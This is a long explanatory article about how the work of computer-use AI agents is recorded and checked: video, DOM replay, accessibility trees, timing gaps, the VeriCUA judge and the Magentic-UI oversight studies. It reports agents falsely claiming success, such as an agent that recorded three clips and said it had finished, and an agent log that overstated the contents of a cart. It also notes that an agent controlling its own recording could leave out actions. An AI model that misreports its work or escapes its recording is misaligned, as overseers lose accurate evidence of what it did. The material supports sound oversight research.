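Cloudflare's recordings were still in beta in September 2026. Cloudflare's *Session recording* is frank about what they leave out:

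| Part of the page | In the replay |
|---|---|
| Canvas | A blank placeholder |
| Frames from other sites | Contents missing |
| Video and audio | The player's structure, but neither the content nor whether it was playing |
| WebGL (3D graphics) | Missing |
| Input fields | Contents masked by default |
| Pages that change constantly | Recorded, but the log may become very large |

Most of this matches Dhami's list, and it comes from a company with an interest in making DOM replay look good. But a developer who knows that frames from other sites are always blank will be suspicious of a blank area. Some of Browserbase's customers may not have had that warning.

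Constant change can stop a recording as well as inflate the log. Sentry's *Session Replay Troubleshooting for Browser JavaScript* describes a limit on page changes beyond which recording stops. Cloudflare limits recordings to two hours, so the six-hour session above would lose at least its last four hours.

Masking input fields is a choice. By default, rrweb masks only passwords, Cloudflare masks every input field, and Grafana, which sells monitoring software, masks both input fields and all other text on the page. The broader defaults make sense for recording members of the public, who never asked a website to keep what they typed, but they are more awkward for agents, because an agent's owner often wants to check what it typed.

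Developers can also retrieve Cloudflare's log of the requests the browser sent and the responses it received, including their contents where available. An amount masked in the replay may therefore appear in the request that submitted the form. A card number may appear there too, so a company that relies on masking to protect its customers should also check the network log.

The products also differ in who decides to record. Browserbase records every session unless the customer turns recording off. Cloudflare records only if the developer asks for it when the session begins, so recording can't be turned on partway through. Kernel lets the developer stop recording while a person handles something private. In the example from OpenHands' *Browser Session Recording*, a guide for an open-source agent toolkit that also uses rrweb, the agent starts and stops the recording itself, as instructed. This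 is fine for debugging but weak as evidence, because an agent that failed to start recording, or stopped too early, would leave out part of what it did.

### One wrong amount

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier's invoice for $450.00 through a web form. It enters 4500 in the "Amount" field and clicks "Pay". The thank-you page doesn't show the amount, and a week later the finance department notices that the agent paid $4,500.

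In a video, the reviewer can read "4500" in the box if the field was in view and the page stayed open long enough for the recorder to capture it. They still have to find the right few seconds and notice the missing decimal point. If the invoice was open in another tab, they can switch to that tab and read the correct figure.

In Cloudflare's masked replay, the reviewer sees the agent click on "Amount", enter something and click "Pay". The reviewer can read the invoice total if it was ordinary text on a page, but can't read the amount the agent entered. A correct payment would look much the same in replay. With rrweb's own defaults, the reviewer could see the amount and find it by searching the log.

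An accessibility tree would list a text box named "Amount" with the value "4500". Because the value is text, a simple program could compare it with the invoice in every run, and an AI judge wouldn't have to read it from an image. But a tree saved before the agent typed would show an empty box, and one saved after the page changed wouldn't include the box at all. If the site's developers never labelled the field, the tree may not make clear what the 4500 was for.

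None of the three necessarily shows who made the mistake. The agent might have typed "450.0" into a form whose script removed the decimal point. To find out, the reviewer would compare the amount in the field with the text in the agent's action log. An rrweb option, off by default, could also help by marking whether an entry came directly from the user. The amount the supplier charged is persisted state, and the reviewer would have to look for it in the supplier's records or on the bank statement.

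### Choosing a record

Video is the best of these records for questions about appearance, such as whether a warning was visible when the agent clicked. It captures frames, canvases and images as they appeared at the time, without needing to load them from the site again.

An unmasked DOM log or a well-timed accessibility tree is better for exact values, because the reviewer can copy the text and check which field it belonged to. A DOM log is also the practical way to find every session in which a certain message appeared, unless the message was in a frame or canvas that the recorder couldn't read. The network log shows what the browser sent to the site.

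If a company can keep only one visual record of sessions that someone may later contest, video is the safer choice. Video can miss things too, but a missing tab or a gap in the timeline is easier to notice than wrong content on a rebuilt page. Where the contents of fields matter, the company should also keep a text record. Browserbase's dashboard partly provides such a record. According to Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API*, it plays the video next to the network requests and console messages from the same moment, so a reviewer who sees the agent click "Pay" can check what the browser sent.

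## What happens between and outside the screenshots

Even a complete video of the screen can differ from what the agent saw, because the agent works from single screenshots and takes time to act on each one. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured this delay, called the observation-to-action gap, on ten desktop tasks and found a mean of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23.

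The tasks came from OSWorld, a widely used benchmark for desktop agents, and involved managing files, running commands in a terminal and using a browser. Claude Opus 4.6 did all ten on one Ubuntu virtual machine. Xu's software recorded the time when it captured a screenshot and again when it sent the resulting click or keystroke to the operating system. The gap between those two times includes the model's reasoning and the round trip to the model provider's servers, but not the time the application took to respond.

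Ten tasks are enough to show that the gap lasts seconds rather than milliseconds, but too few to estimate the average precisely. The standard deviation was 3.59 seconds, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. This assumes the ten tasks resemble the ones an agent would normally get. In 45 later trials, where the same model had to press "Place Order" on a simple checkout page, the gap averaged 4.06 seconds. In one trial with a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-plus, it reached 35.2 seconds.

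The gaps add up over a long run. For 100 steps at the mean:

100 × 6.51 seconds = 651 seconds, or about 11 minutes

The page could change at any point in those 11 minutes without the agent detecting it. The 95% interval gives a range of about 6.5 to 15 minutes for the total.

Usually, nothing important changes on the screen between a screenshot and the action that follows it. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao et al., 2026) captured the screen ten times a second while an agent worked through 100 OSWorld tasks, three times each. Apart from trivial changes such as a blinking cursor, the screen changed between the screenshot and the action in 17.4% of steps. The area around the target changed in that interval for only 1.2% of clicks and other targeted actions.

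OSWorld's desktops are mostly static, though. Su and colleagues also ran 49 web tasks on pages that keep changing, such as live dashboards, carousels and games. On these pages, with their software's last-moment check of the target switched off, the target changed before 15.9% of targeted actions.

### When the page changes before the click

Jiang and colleagues give an ordinary example from the Forbes homepage. After the page loads, the agent takes a screenshot and decides where to click to continue reading. An advertisement then loads and covers part of the same area. The click lands on the advertisement, and the browser goes to the advertiser's page.

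A reviewer with only the screenshots would see the Forbes page, a click in a sensible place, and then an advertiser's page. They might conclude that the agent had misread the screen or that the action log was wrong. A video would show the advertisement appearing before the click.

The advertisement is an example of a layout change, in which something on the page moves, disappears or gets covered. Jiang and colleagues also describe data changes, in which the page looks much the same but a value on it is different. Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a ticket for no more than $600. The screenshot shows $500, the price refreshes to $700 while the model reasons, and the agent presses a "Buy" button that hasn't moved. Someone who checks only the screenshot taken before the click would think the agent followed the instruction, even though the bill makes it look as if the agent ignored the limit.

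The remaining category is expiry, in which an action stops being valid after a certain time. An agent might read a one-time password from the screen and submit it after it has expired. If the agent always takes longer than the password lasts, it can fail repeatedly. The screenshots may not show the problem, since an expired password can look exactly like a valid one.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Seven agents clicked on the wrong thing when the layout changed. The other three picked elements from the page's structure instead of clicking at screen coordinates, so if an element was gone, the click usually failed rather than landing on something else. But all ten missed deadlines, and all ten acted on outdated data, since an agent can find the right button and still rely on a price that has changed.

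### Checking again just before acting

One defence is to recheck the page immediately before each action. In Jiang and colleagues' version, the browser reports any change to the page's elements or their sizes while the model is reasoning. If it reports one before the agent acts, the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

The researchers added this to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed in all 14 of their test cases. It prevented every failure in ten runs of each case and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Telling the agent to be careful about page updates had made no difference.

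The recheck doesn't fully close the gap, because the check and the click are separate operations. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between them, which adds up to 13 seconds of exposure over 100 steps instead of 11 minutes. To remove the remaining exposure, they suggest that browsers let an agent attach a condition to a click, such as that the button's identity and position haven't changed, and refuse the click if the condition no longer holds.

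A bigger practical problem is that pages often change for harmless reasons, and a strict check stops the agent each time. Xu's version compares screenshots and cancels a click if the area around it looks different, or if more than 0.2% of the rest of the screen has changed. When Su and colleagues tried it on their changing web pages, the success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. Those drops are not much larger than the variation between runs, but harmless changes are a plausible cause, because comparing pixels can't distinguish a dashboard's routine refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

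Su and colleagues compared this with their own alternative, a small model that monitors the screen for changes that matter. It raised success to 44.2% with the first model and made no difference with the second. The sample code in OpenAI's developer guide has a much simpler check, which looks up the current position of the one control the agent may click and blocks any click outside it. That would catch a button that had moved, but not a new price or an advertisement covering the button.

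Xu demonstrated that a page can also change without a visible trace, so matching screenshots do not prove that a click did what it seemed to do. To confirm that a payment went to the right place, a reviewer needs the network log or the records of the bank or merchant.

### Moments without a picture

A visual record leaves things out even when nothing goes wrong between screenshots, and the cause of an omission determines which other record could fill it. The most common cause is the time between screenshots. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval at 3–5 seconds. A notice that appears and disappears within that interval is missing from the stills, as is most of a video playing on the page.

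In one of Li and Shi's tests, an agent had to count how many of the five customer reviews in a rotating carousel contained the word "excellent". A screenshot could show at most one review. Their software sampled the screen about three times a second, passed up to five extra frames to the model at each step, and had the model write a short description of what was new. The agent gave the right answer, two, in three steps.

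The extra frames would also help a reviewer, but software that picks frames for an agent can still miss what a reviewer needs. Li and Shi's software skips a frame if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last frame it kept. On a 1280-by-720 screen, 1% is 9,216 pixels, so the software could miss a price changing from $500 to $700, which alters only one digit. A continuous video or a DOM log would be more likely to capture that change.

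Screenshots don't record sound. In another test, a speaker in an online meeting moved a product launch to April 28 while the slide on the screen stayed the same. Li and Shi added automatic transcripts to capture what was said, but these cover only speech. A reviewer would need the audio itself to know whether an error chime sounded.

Newer agents also take fewer screenshots per action, because they send several actions at once. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed agents on 50 tasks selected from OSWorld. At its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.1 actions per task, sent in 5.9 batches. With one screenshot after each batch, about 13 of the 19 actions would have no screenshot of their own. If a batch fills in a name, a date and an amount and then presses "Submit", the next screenshot may show only a confirmation page.

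Batching actions doesn't necessarily shorten the gap between observation and action. Based on Aggarwal and colleagues' timings, GPT-6 Astra spent up to about 13 seconds per batch on model calls and related processing. There are fewer gaps, but each can be long, and the later actions in a batch rely on an even older screenshot.

Developers have little reason to stop letting agents take several actions per model call. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action at a time, at its highest tested reasoning setting, its score stayed at 91.6% but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. A better way to keep records would be to have the software save a frame after every action without sending it to the model. The agent would still wait for each capture, but not for a model call.

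In an older version of its guide, OpenAI told developers to run all the actions in a batch and then take one screenshot. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI now recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the computer. One program can contain many actions, repeat them or choose between them, and it returns a screenshot only if the model included an instruction to take one. In its sample instructions, OpenAI also tells the model to keep screenshots in memory, so a developer who wants a lasting record has to save them separately.

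Sometimes the software takes a screenshot too early to show the result of an action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster connection that returned screenshots within 2–28 milliseconds of an action, compared with 2–3 seconds on standard systems. After GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" dialog, the first screenshot didn't show it. The agent did nothing else before requesting a second screenshot 5.8 seconds later, and that one showed the dialog.

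Slower systems have the same problem less often. In Su and colleagues' ordinary OSWorld runs, 9.6% of steps relied on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing. Half of all screens settled within 1.22 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 seconds, so no fixed delay suits every action. A video that keeps running after the last action would usually show the eventual result.

### Things outside the picture

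A screenshot of a browser normally shows only the visible part of one page. If a hotel displays its price at the top and "non-refundable" further down, an agent can book the room without the condition appearing in any screenshot. A full-page capture or a DOM log would preserve the text, but neither would prove that the agent read it. The reviewer would also need to know what the software sent to the model.

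Other tabs and windows need their own recordings. For example, if a site opens a receipt in a new tab while the recorder stays on the old one, the reviewer has no picture of the order number. Recording each tab, as Browserbase does, would fill that gap. Recording the whole desktop would cover other programs as long as their windows were visible.

A screenshot can miss part of the interface even when the right tab is in view. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that the operating system draws some dropdown menus, and a capture of the browser page doesn't include them. The agent appears to fail at a simple task when it can't see the menu. A desktop recording would show the menu, and a reviewer who compared the recording with the agent's screenshots would see why the agent was stuck.

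Shrinking a screenshot can also remove detail. Developers often scale screenshots down before sending them to a model, and in Anthropic's example, a 16-pixel checkbox on a very high-resolution display ends up about 5 pixels wide. Keeping both versions helps because the small one may not show a reviewer whether the box was ticked, and the original alone may lead the reviewer to blame the agent for missing something it could barely see.

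### Effects that don't appear on the screen

Agents don't always use the mouse and keyboard. When the model can't see a menu, Anthropic suggests running JavaScript or changing the DOM directly. The page may then change without a visible click, or something may change elsewhere while the page stays the same. The examples below are invented, but they describe ordinary situations.

| Effect | What the pictures miss | Record that would show it |
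|---|---|---|
| Network request | The agent presses "Pay" once, but the browser sends the order twice | The network log, and the merchant's list of orders |
| Shell command | The agent deletes a folder while a browser fills the screen | A log of commands and their output, and a list of files before and after |
| Clipboard | The agent copies an account number, and another program replaces it before the agent pastes | A log of clipboard changes, or the text in the field after pasting |
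| Background save | A program saves the agent's changes after the final screenshot | The saved file and its version history |

A command log shows what the agent tried to do, but a command can fail. With the programs that OpenAI recommends, a reviewer needs both the code and its output, because the code may contain several possible actions and the output may show which ones ran. In the sample setup, the model also chooses what its program prints and which images it returns, so a log from separate software is again more reliable.

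A screen can show a change that the program never stored. OpenAI advises developers to check the saved result before reporting success, and its sample reservation program checks both the saved fields and the confirmation.

### Material that someone removed

Redaction deliberately removes material, usually to protect privacy. A masked field hides only a value, but a pause in recording, like the one in ChatGPT's former agent mode, hides everything done during the pause. If a user takes over to enter a card number and also changes the delivery address, the screenshots can't show who changed it.

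A log of who had control, and when the pause began and ended, would narrow the possibilities without revealing the card number. The merchant's account history might show when the address changed. If the company also needs the hidden values, it could keep an unredacted copy that very few people can open.

Editing can remove events from a finished recording. Suppose a manager receives a two-minute clip from a forty-minute session. The clip shows a warning that a file already exists, and then the agent replacing the file. The editor cut the five minutes in between, when the agent asked for permission and the user said yes. Every remaining frame is genuine, but the agent appears to have ignored the warning.

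The uncut recording and the conversation log would correct that impression. Editors can reduce the risk by listing their cuts and keeping the original timestamps visible. If someone has deleted the original, a separate timestamped action log can still reveal that five minutes are missing, and may show what the agent did during them.

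## VeriCUA: checking the recording against the machine

Saved files, databases and settings can fill many of the gaps in a recording, but someone has to know where to look. VeriCUA, an AI judge from Google and the University of Hong Kong, automates that search. After an agent finishes, VeriCUA can examine the recording, the machine the agent used, or both. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the judge's verdicts with and without access to stored data, which gives a rough measure of how much a judge can determine from the recording alone.

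### Screen state and persisted state

For many desktop tasks, the evidence a judge needs is not on the screen. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, sorted 321 desktop runs by the evidence a judge would need. A judge could typically assess only 40 of them from the interface. Another 192 produced a file that the judge had to inspect, and 89 changed a setting or something else out of sight. The collection leans towards work on documents, so the proportions would be different for, say, web shopping.

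A computer draws the screen from stored data and leaves some of it out. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) point out in *StateAct* that different stored data can therefore produce the same picture, so no judge can always work out the data from the picture. A spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 might contain a formula adding up five other cells, or a number somebody typed in. If one of the five cells changes, only the formula will update the total. In another of their examples, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The copy in the Downloads folder had all 14, but the calendar had saved only eight.

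A screenshot can also make a success look like a failure. In one of Shi and colleagues' runs, the agent updated a spreadsheet through the command line, but the open window still showed the old figures. A judge with only the screenshots marked the run as failed. A second judge, which used the same model but could open the file, found the new values.

Web forms have a smaller version of the same problem. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual controls, counts some tasks as done only after the agent presses a button such as "Apply" or "Save". A frame captured just before the button press shows the right option selected, although the page hasn't yet accepted it.

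For some tasks, though, the screen is the best evidence. *AndroidWorld* (2024), a set of 116 tasks on an Android phone, mostly checks results in the phone's files, databases and settings, but it reads the display to see whether an agent set a timer correctly. *OS-Omni* (2026) also relies on screen evidence for some calculator and clock tasks. Checking that a title is centred or a chart is readable also requires looking at the result.

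### From an instruction to a verdict

VeriCUA works in four stages. It first inspects the context. On a phone, it finds out which apps are installed, which folders they use and how their databases are organised. If it has only a recording, it goes through the steps, frames and any saved accessibility trees. If the agent's task was to save a note with a certain text, a judge that skipped this stage might guess the wrong folder and conclude that the note didn't exist.

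It then lists the requirements, here that the note exists and contains the text. It marks each requirement as hard, meaning the task fails without it, or soft. The folder it found in the first stage is only a place to look, so a note saved somewhere else still counts unless the user named a folder.

Next, VeriCUA looks for evidence, choosing each check based on what it has already found. It can enlarge part of a frame, search the action log, list a folder or query a database. If a screenshot shows the right text but not whether the app saved it, VeriCUA can read the file.

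Finally, it marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The run is a success if all the hard requirements are met and a failure if any of them is unmet. Otherwise the run is unresolved.

This last stage follows fixed rules, so the model can't just give an overall impression. Every finding must cite a check that the software ran, and the software rejects any citation that doesn't match one. On a live machine, one suitable observation of stored data is enough to mark a requirement as met, but marking it unmet takes two separate checks that agree. Requiring more evidence for unmet makes sense, because a search that finds no file may have been run in the wrong place.

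When VeriCUA has a recording, it reviews the material up to three times, looking first for support for each requirement and then for contradictions. It marks a requirement as met only if it finds support in every completed pass.

### Attested and asserted evidence

Sun and colleagues also restrict what counts as supporting evidence. Attested evidence is an observation of the task's actual state, such as a file, a database entry or a frame captured after the action. Asserted evidence records what the agent intended or claimed, including its reasoning, its message that it has finished, and a pre-action frame offered as proof that the action worked. Asserted evidence can suggest where to look, but it is never enough on its own to mark a requirement as met.

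The same image can be attested or asserted evidence, depending on the question. In the museum errand, the basket page is attested evidence that the agent put a ticket in the basket, but only asserted evidence that it paid.

VeriCUA also tracks whether an observation came from stored data or only from the screen, because the screen can confirm that edited text is visible but not that the app saved it.

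### Adding files and databases

The most direct comparison comes from AndroidWorld. Sun and colleagues ran agents on an emulated phone and saved a snapshot of it after each run for VeriCUA to examine. VeriCUA could inspect only the interface in one setting, but could also read files and databases in the other.

The published percentages imply 74 runs, of which 33 succeeded and 41 failed according to the benchmark's official check. The other counts in this table follow from the same percentages.

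| | Interface only | With files and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 33 of 74 (45%) | 61 of 74 (82%) |
| Successes accepted (recall) | 19 of 33 (57.6%) | 29 of 33 (87.9%) |
| Successes rejected | 1 of 33 | 0 of 33 |
| Failures rejected | 10 of 41 | 29 of 41 |
| Failures accepted (false positives) | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Decided runs judged correctly | 29 of 33 (87.9%) | 58 of 61 (95.1%) |

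The deciding rate in the first row is the share of runs for which VeriCUA found enough evidence to say "success" or "failure". It left 41 runs undecided when it had only the interface, and 13 when it could also check stored data. With the stored data, it correctly identified ten more successes and 19 more failures. A file or database entry supported each of these additional correct decisions.

VeriCUA accepted three failed runs both with and without stored data. The data mainly let it decide runs it would otherwise have marked "unknown." That is still a large gain for anyone with many runs to review, because a person has to check each unresolved run.

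The gap probably overstates what stored data adds, for two reasons. First, AndroidWorld's official check uses the same stored data that VeriCUA can read. For example, it checks whether an agent sent a text message by looking it up in the phone's database, so some of the improvement comes from consulting the record that produced the label. Second, VeriCUA is read-only, so it can view the screen the agent left open but can't tap through to another one, as a person would.

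Pictures still added information that stored data lacked. On a harder set of AndroidWorld runs, Sun and colleagues had VeriCUA judge each run several times using code and structured screen data, then added a pass that examined screenshots and image files. With that pass, agreement with the official labels and the share of runs VeriCUA decided both reached 87%. The visual pass helped even when the total number of passes stayed the same.

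### More decisions without more accuracy

The second comparison used recordings from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. VeriCUA had no access to the sites, so the comparison tested which part of the recording helped.

| Input | Runs decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 33% | 80.0% |
| Screenshots and accessibility trees | 75% | 80.0% |
| Accessibility trees | 85% | 76.7% |

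Adding the trees more than doubled the deciding rate but left accuracy exactly where it was. The explanation lies in how VeriCUA treats unresolved runs. Before it starts looking for evidence in a recording, a model reads the last five frames and the agent's log and makes a quick initial judgment. VeriCUA sets this aside and uses it only if the search for evidence fails to settle the run. Every recorded run therefore gets a verdict, and the accuracy figure mixes two kinds:

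accuracy = d × p + (1 − d) × q

Here d is the deciding rate, p is the share of decided runs that VeriCUA got right, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the initial judgment got right. Deciding more runs improves accuracy only if VeriCUA's added decisions are right more often than the initial judgments they replace.

In 100 runs, VeriCUA would base 33 verdicts on evidence and 67 on its initial judgment if it had only screenshots. With the trees added, it would base 75 on evidence and 25 on its initial judgment. It gets 80 right either way, so on balance the verdicts based on evidence were no more accurate than the initial judgments they replaced. One likely reason is that the runs VeriCUA can settle with evidence are often the easier ones, which the initial judgment also gets right. Across 715 WebArena recordings, 88.4% of the initial judgments of "failure" were correct, compared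 with 92.0% of those that the search for evidence confirmed.

For the phone runs, VeriCUA had no initial judgment to default to, and Sun and colleagues counted unresolved runs as failures. About two-thirds of the unresolved runs had failed, but this misclassified the successes among them. Resolving more runs therefore raised accuracy from 77.0% to 90.5%.

The extra decisions on WebArena are still useful because a reviewer can check the line of the tree that a verdict cites and knows which verdicts are guesses. Relying on trees alone is riskier because they leave out images and much of the layout, so VeriCUA probably reached some confident verdicts without access to the relevant part of the page. Sun and colleagues don't state how many runs this comparison covered. The percentages are consistent with as few as 60 runs, in which case 80.0% and 76.7% differ by two runs.

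### Three clips and some cheap shoes

One AndroidWorld agent had to record a video, but it recorded three clips and reported that it had finished. Two simpler judges accepted the run. One used the final screenshot, and the other used a checking program that a model had written for the task.

VeriCUA rejected it after reading the phone's media store. Its instructions require it to take quantities literally, so "take one video" means "exactly one new video was created, not at least one". Counting new videos requires knowing what was on the phone at the start, so the software saves a record of the apps' storage before each run. Without that record, VeriCUA couldn't have determined whether two of the clips were on the phone before the run.

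A complete screen recording would probably have revealed the mistake too, since the agent must have started recording three times. But the reviewer would have had to watch for it, whereas the media store shows the number of clips directly. The evidence can establish that number, but whether three clips is a failure depends on the wording of the task, since some users would be happy with three.

In the shopping run, the last screenshot showed cheap shoes, which looked like what the user had asked for. But the accessibility tree saved with the recording listed products above the price limit, and it identified the page as keyword search results rather than the category page the task called for. VeriCUA didn't have to use the shop's database this time, because the evidence was already in the accessibility tree, which a person watching a replay wouldn't normally open.

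Sometimes the evidence that a run failed is in an ordinary frame that a judge didn't look at. One agent had to find a nearby park and gave a convincing reply, and two of three simpler judges accepted the run, but a map 18 steps earlier showed a closer park. In a long desktop run, all the judges that Sun and colleagues compared with VeriCUA accepted an exported image, although a preview frame showed the text at the top instead of in the centre.

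### False reports and the cost of catching them

Agents often report success when they have failed, and VeriCUA rejected about 80% of these false reports. The figure covers phone tasks, desktop tasks from OSWorld, and scientific software tasks from ScienceBoard. It probably counts unresolved runs as rejections, as the study's other scores for live machines do. VeriCUA accepted the other fifth or so, which is too many if nobody checks the accepted runs.

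VeriCUA accepted fewer failed runs than the simpler judges did. On OSWorld, it accepted 13.9% of failed runs, compared with 27.9% for a judge given only the final screenshot. On ScienceBoard, the figures were 5.4% and 24.8%. VeriCUA gave no verdict on 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the ScienceBoard runs, which partly explains its lower rates.

Checking a phone run took about 39,200 tokens (the units of text and image data that models process and providers charge for) and 97 seconds. The model-written checking program took 16,200 tokens and a minute. Checking a recording took 150,000–208,000 tokens for a WebArena run and 345,000–378,000 for a run from OSReward, a collection of recordings with human labels. Three simpler judges together used at most 61,000. A database query returns a few lines, while searching a recording means loading one image after another, so checking the stored data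 is usually cheaper for a company that has access to it.

### When the official label is wrong

These scores all measure agreement with labels, and some of the labels are wrong. *MAPLE* (2026), a study of a phone agent, notes that AndroidWorld's fixed checks can mark an agent as failed when it completed the task by a valid but unexpected route.

Sun and colleagues looked for such cases among 814 recorded runs. VeriCUA's decided verdict contradicted the official label in 81 of them. They gave those 81 to a model from a different family without showing it either verdict. Its verdict matched VeriCUA's in 51 runs, matched the label in 20 and was uncertain in 10. In the live OSWorld test, they attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives to errors in the official check. That would leave about ten failed runs that VeriCUA wrongly accepted.

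This audit has its own weaknesses. The second model judged each run from a recording, using at most ten frames and the agent's log, so it could have missed anything they didn't capture. The audit also examined only disagreements, so it would have missed any run that VeriCUA and the label both got wrong.

Human evaluations provide stronger evidence. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judge on OSWorld. The judge agreed with the official scripts on 83.1% of one agent's runs and with human evaluators on 92.9% of the same runs, so its apparent error rate fell by more than half when people supplied the labels.

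A judge with access to stored data can still misunderstand the task. Yang and colleagues built a final check that inspects the saved result without reading the agent's account of its work. It caught the calendar with six missing events, but it passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly cases where the file was in place but its contents were wrong. When the judge misreads a source the same way the agent did, it arrives at the same wrong value and approves it.

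### Machines that nobody else can open

VeriCUA had root access to the phone (complete control over its files), so it could read every database that the official check could. *AndroidWorld* makes this possible by using apps that need no login and keep their data on the device.

Banks, airlines and the museum in the earlier example keep their records on their own servers and won't let a customer's software query them. For a ticket purchase, VeriCUA could use only the recording, the confirmation email and whatever the museum's site displays. The increase from 45% to 82% therefore applies much more to machines the reviewer controls, such as a company's own desktops, than to the web.

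A judge that can operate the interface could recover some of the difference. To confirm a book purchase, for instance, it can open the shop's order page. On AndroidWorld, Cui and colleagues let their judge use the phone but gave it no command line, since phones don't normally offer one. It still agreed with the official labels on 93.1% of runs by one agent. In their desktop tests, accuracy fell more when the judge lost the ability to operate the interface than when it lost its command-line and programming tools.

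The disadvantage of inspecting the machine is that the inspection can change it. Opening a message may mark it as read, and a judge that clicks through settings might alter one. Shi and colleagues reran the official check after every inspection because their judge sometimes changed the machine. VeriCUA avoids most of this risk by allowing only read operations. Anyone who may have to defend the evidence later would want the same restriction, or a copy of the machine to work on.

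### Comparing live and recorded checks

The difference between VeriCUA's scores on live machines and on recordings doesn't measure the value of machine access, because the two tests used different sets of runs and treated unresolved runs differently. Unresolved recorded runs got a verdict from the initial judgment, while unresolved live runs counted as failures. On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA scored 94.3% on recorded runs and 90.5% on live ones, so the difference would give machine access a negative value.

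Shi and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by using the same model and the same recorded actions for both kinds of judge. With only the first and last screenshots, the judge assessed 78.5% of the runs correctly. With tools to inspect the machine, it assessed 86.9% correctly but used a median of 14,900 tokens instead of roughly 3,000. Two screenshots show much less than a full recording, so a judge that could search every frame might have closed part of that gap.

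## The Magentic-UI studies: people looking for an agent's errors

A person checking an agent's work usually has to rely on the recording, the agent's own account and anything they can look up themselves, because they can't query databases the way VeriCUA does. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors with this kind of material. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

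The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that keeps an unusually full record. One side of its window shows text, including the plan, a description of each action and summaries of groups of actions. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works, along with a series of screenshots that remain available afterwards. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. When the agent finishes, it adds a "Final Answer" that summarises the process and the result. Several of the researchers helped build Magentic-UI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

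### Pizza, tuna and aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which made it hard to watch everything. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser or try again.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a certain restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save every tuna appetizer on a recipe site to an alphabetised file | 10 | 5 |
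| Work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium | 12 | 10 |

Another 11 attempts ran out of time or hit technical problems. The table shows what the person and the agent achieved together, so a wrong result doesn't always mean the person missed the error.

In the one wrong pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read and believed Magentic-UI's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In VeriCUA's terms, the log entry was asserted evidence and the cart page was attested evidence. The participant could have checked the cart without leaving Magentic-UI.

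In the aquarium task, two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would visit four times in a year. The agent's most common mistake, made in six attempts, was to estimate the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three participants who spotted this wanted to handle it in different ways, using the average, the highest price or weekends only. The researchers were lenient and accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else.

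The agent also assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, whose residents pay less, and left the box for the resident price unticked. An assumption like this is hard to find in a recording because the unticked box is its only trace. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. On the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family did live in the state.

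In the tuna recipe task, the agent usually failed to scroll through the appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. One participant saw that the agent had returned five of the six recipes and decided this was "probably good enough".

### Helpful screenshots, and too many of them

Seven of the 12 participants used the screenshots to check the agent's work, seven used the live view, and six read the text. Only one used neither the screenshots nor the live view. Several said they preferred the visual material, and one described the screenshots as a nice way to catch up on the key points after their attention had drifted.

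Nine participants complained that the text, plans and screenshots were wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful steps. Five asked for the important parts of the screenshots to be highlighted.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) helps explain the complaints. It examined 96 runs by other web agents and marked each step that a reviewer would need to trace or verify the answer. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three qualified. In most of the others, the agent was loading home pages, scrolling, retrying failed actions or following searches that it later abandoned. A reviewer who opened every screenshot would therefore see about three irrelevant ones for each useful one.

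Many of the Magentic-UI participants concentrated on the final result, or looked further only if something in it seemed wrong. This can catch an absurd total, but it can miss an estimated youth price, which looks like any other price. Three participants had doubts about how the agent was working but decided not to check. One of them noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site and chose to trust it anyway.

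### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to shorten the record. The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at finished runs and judged whether the answers were correct or replied that there was insufficient information. Magentic-UI had produced the runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. The flowchart listed the agent's main actions in order. The citation design was a short written justification with underlined phrases. The specification was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions. For a museum membership, for example, one assumption was that the family wouldn't bring guests. Clicking part of any summary opened the relevant screenshots, with yellow highlights, and the full record was still available.

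| Design | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 427 seconds | 11 of 12 |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 294 seconds | 10 of 12 |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 542 seconds | 12 of 12 |

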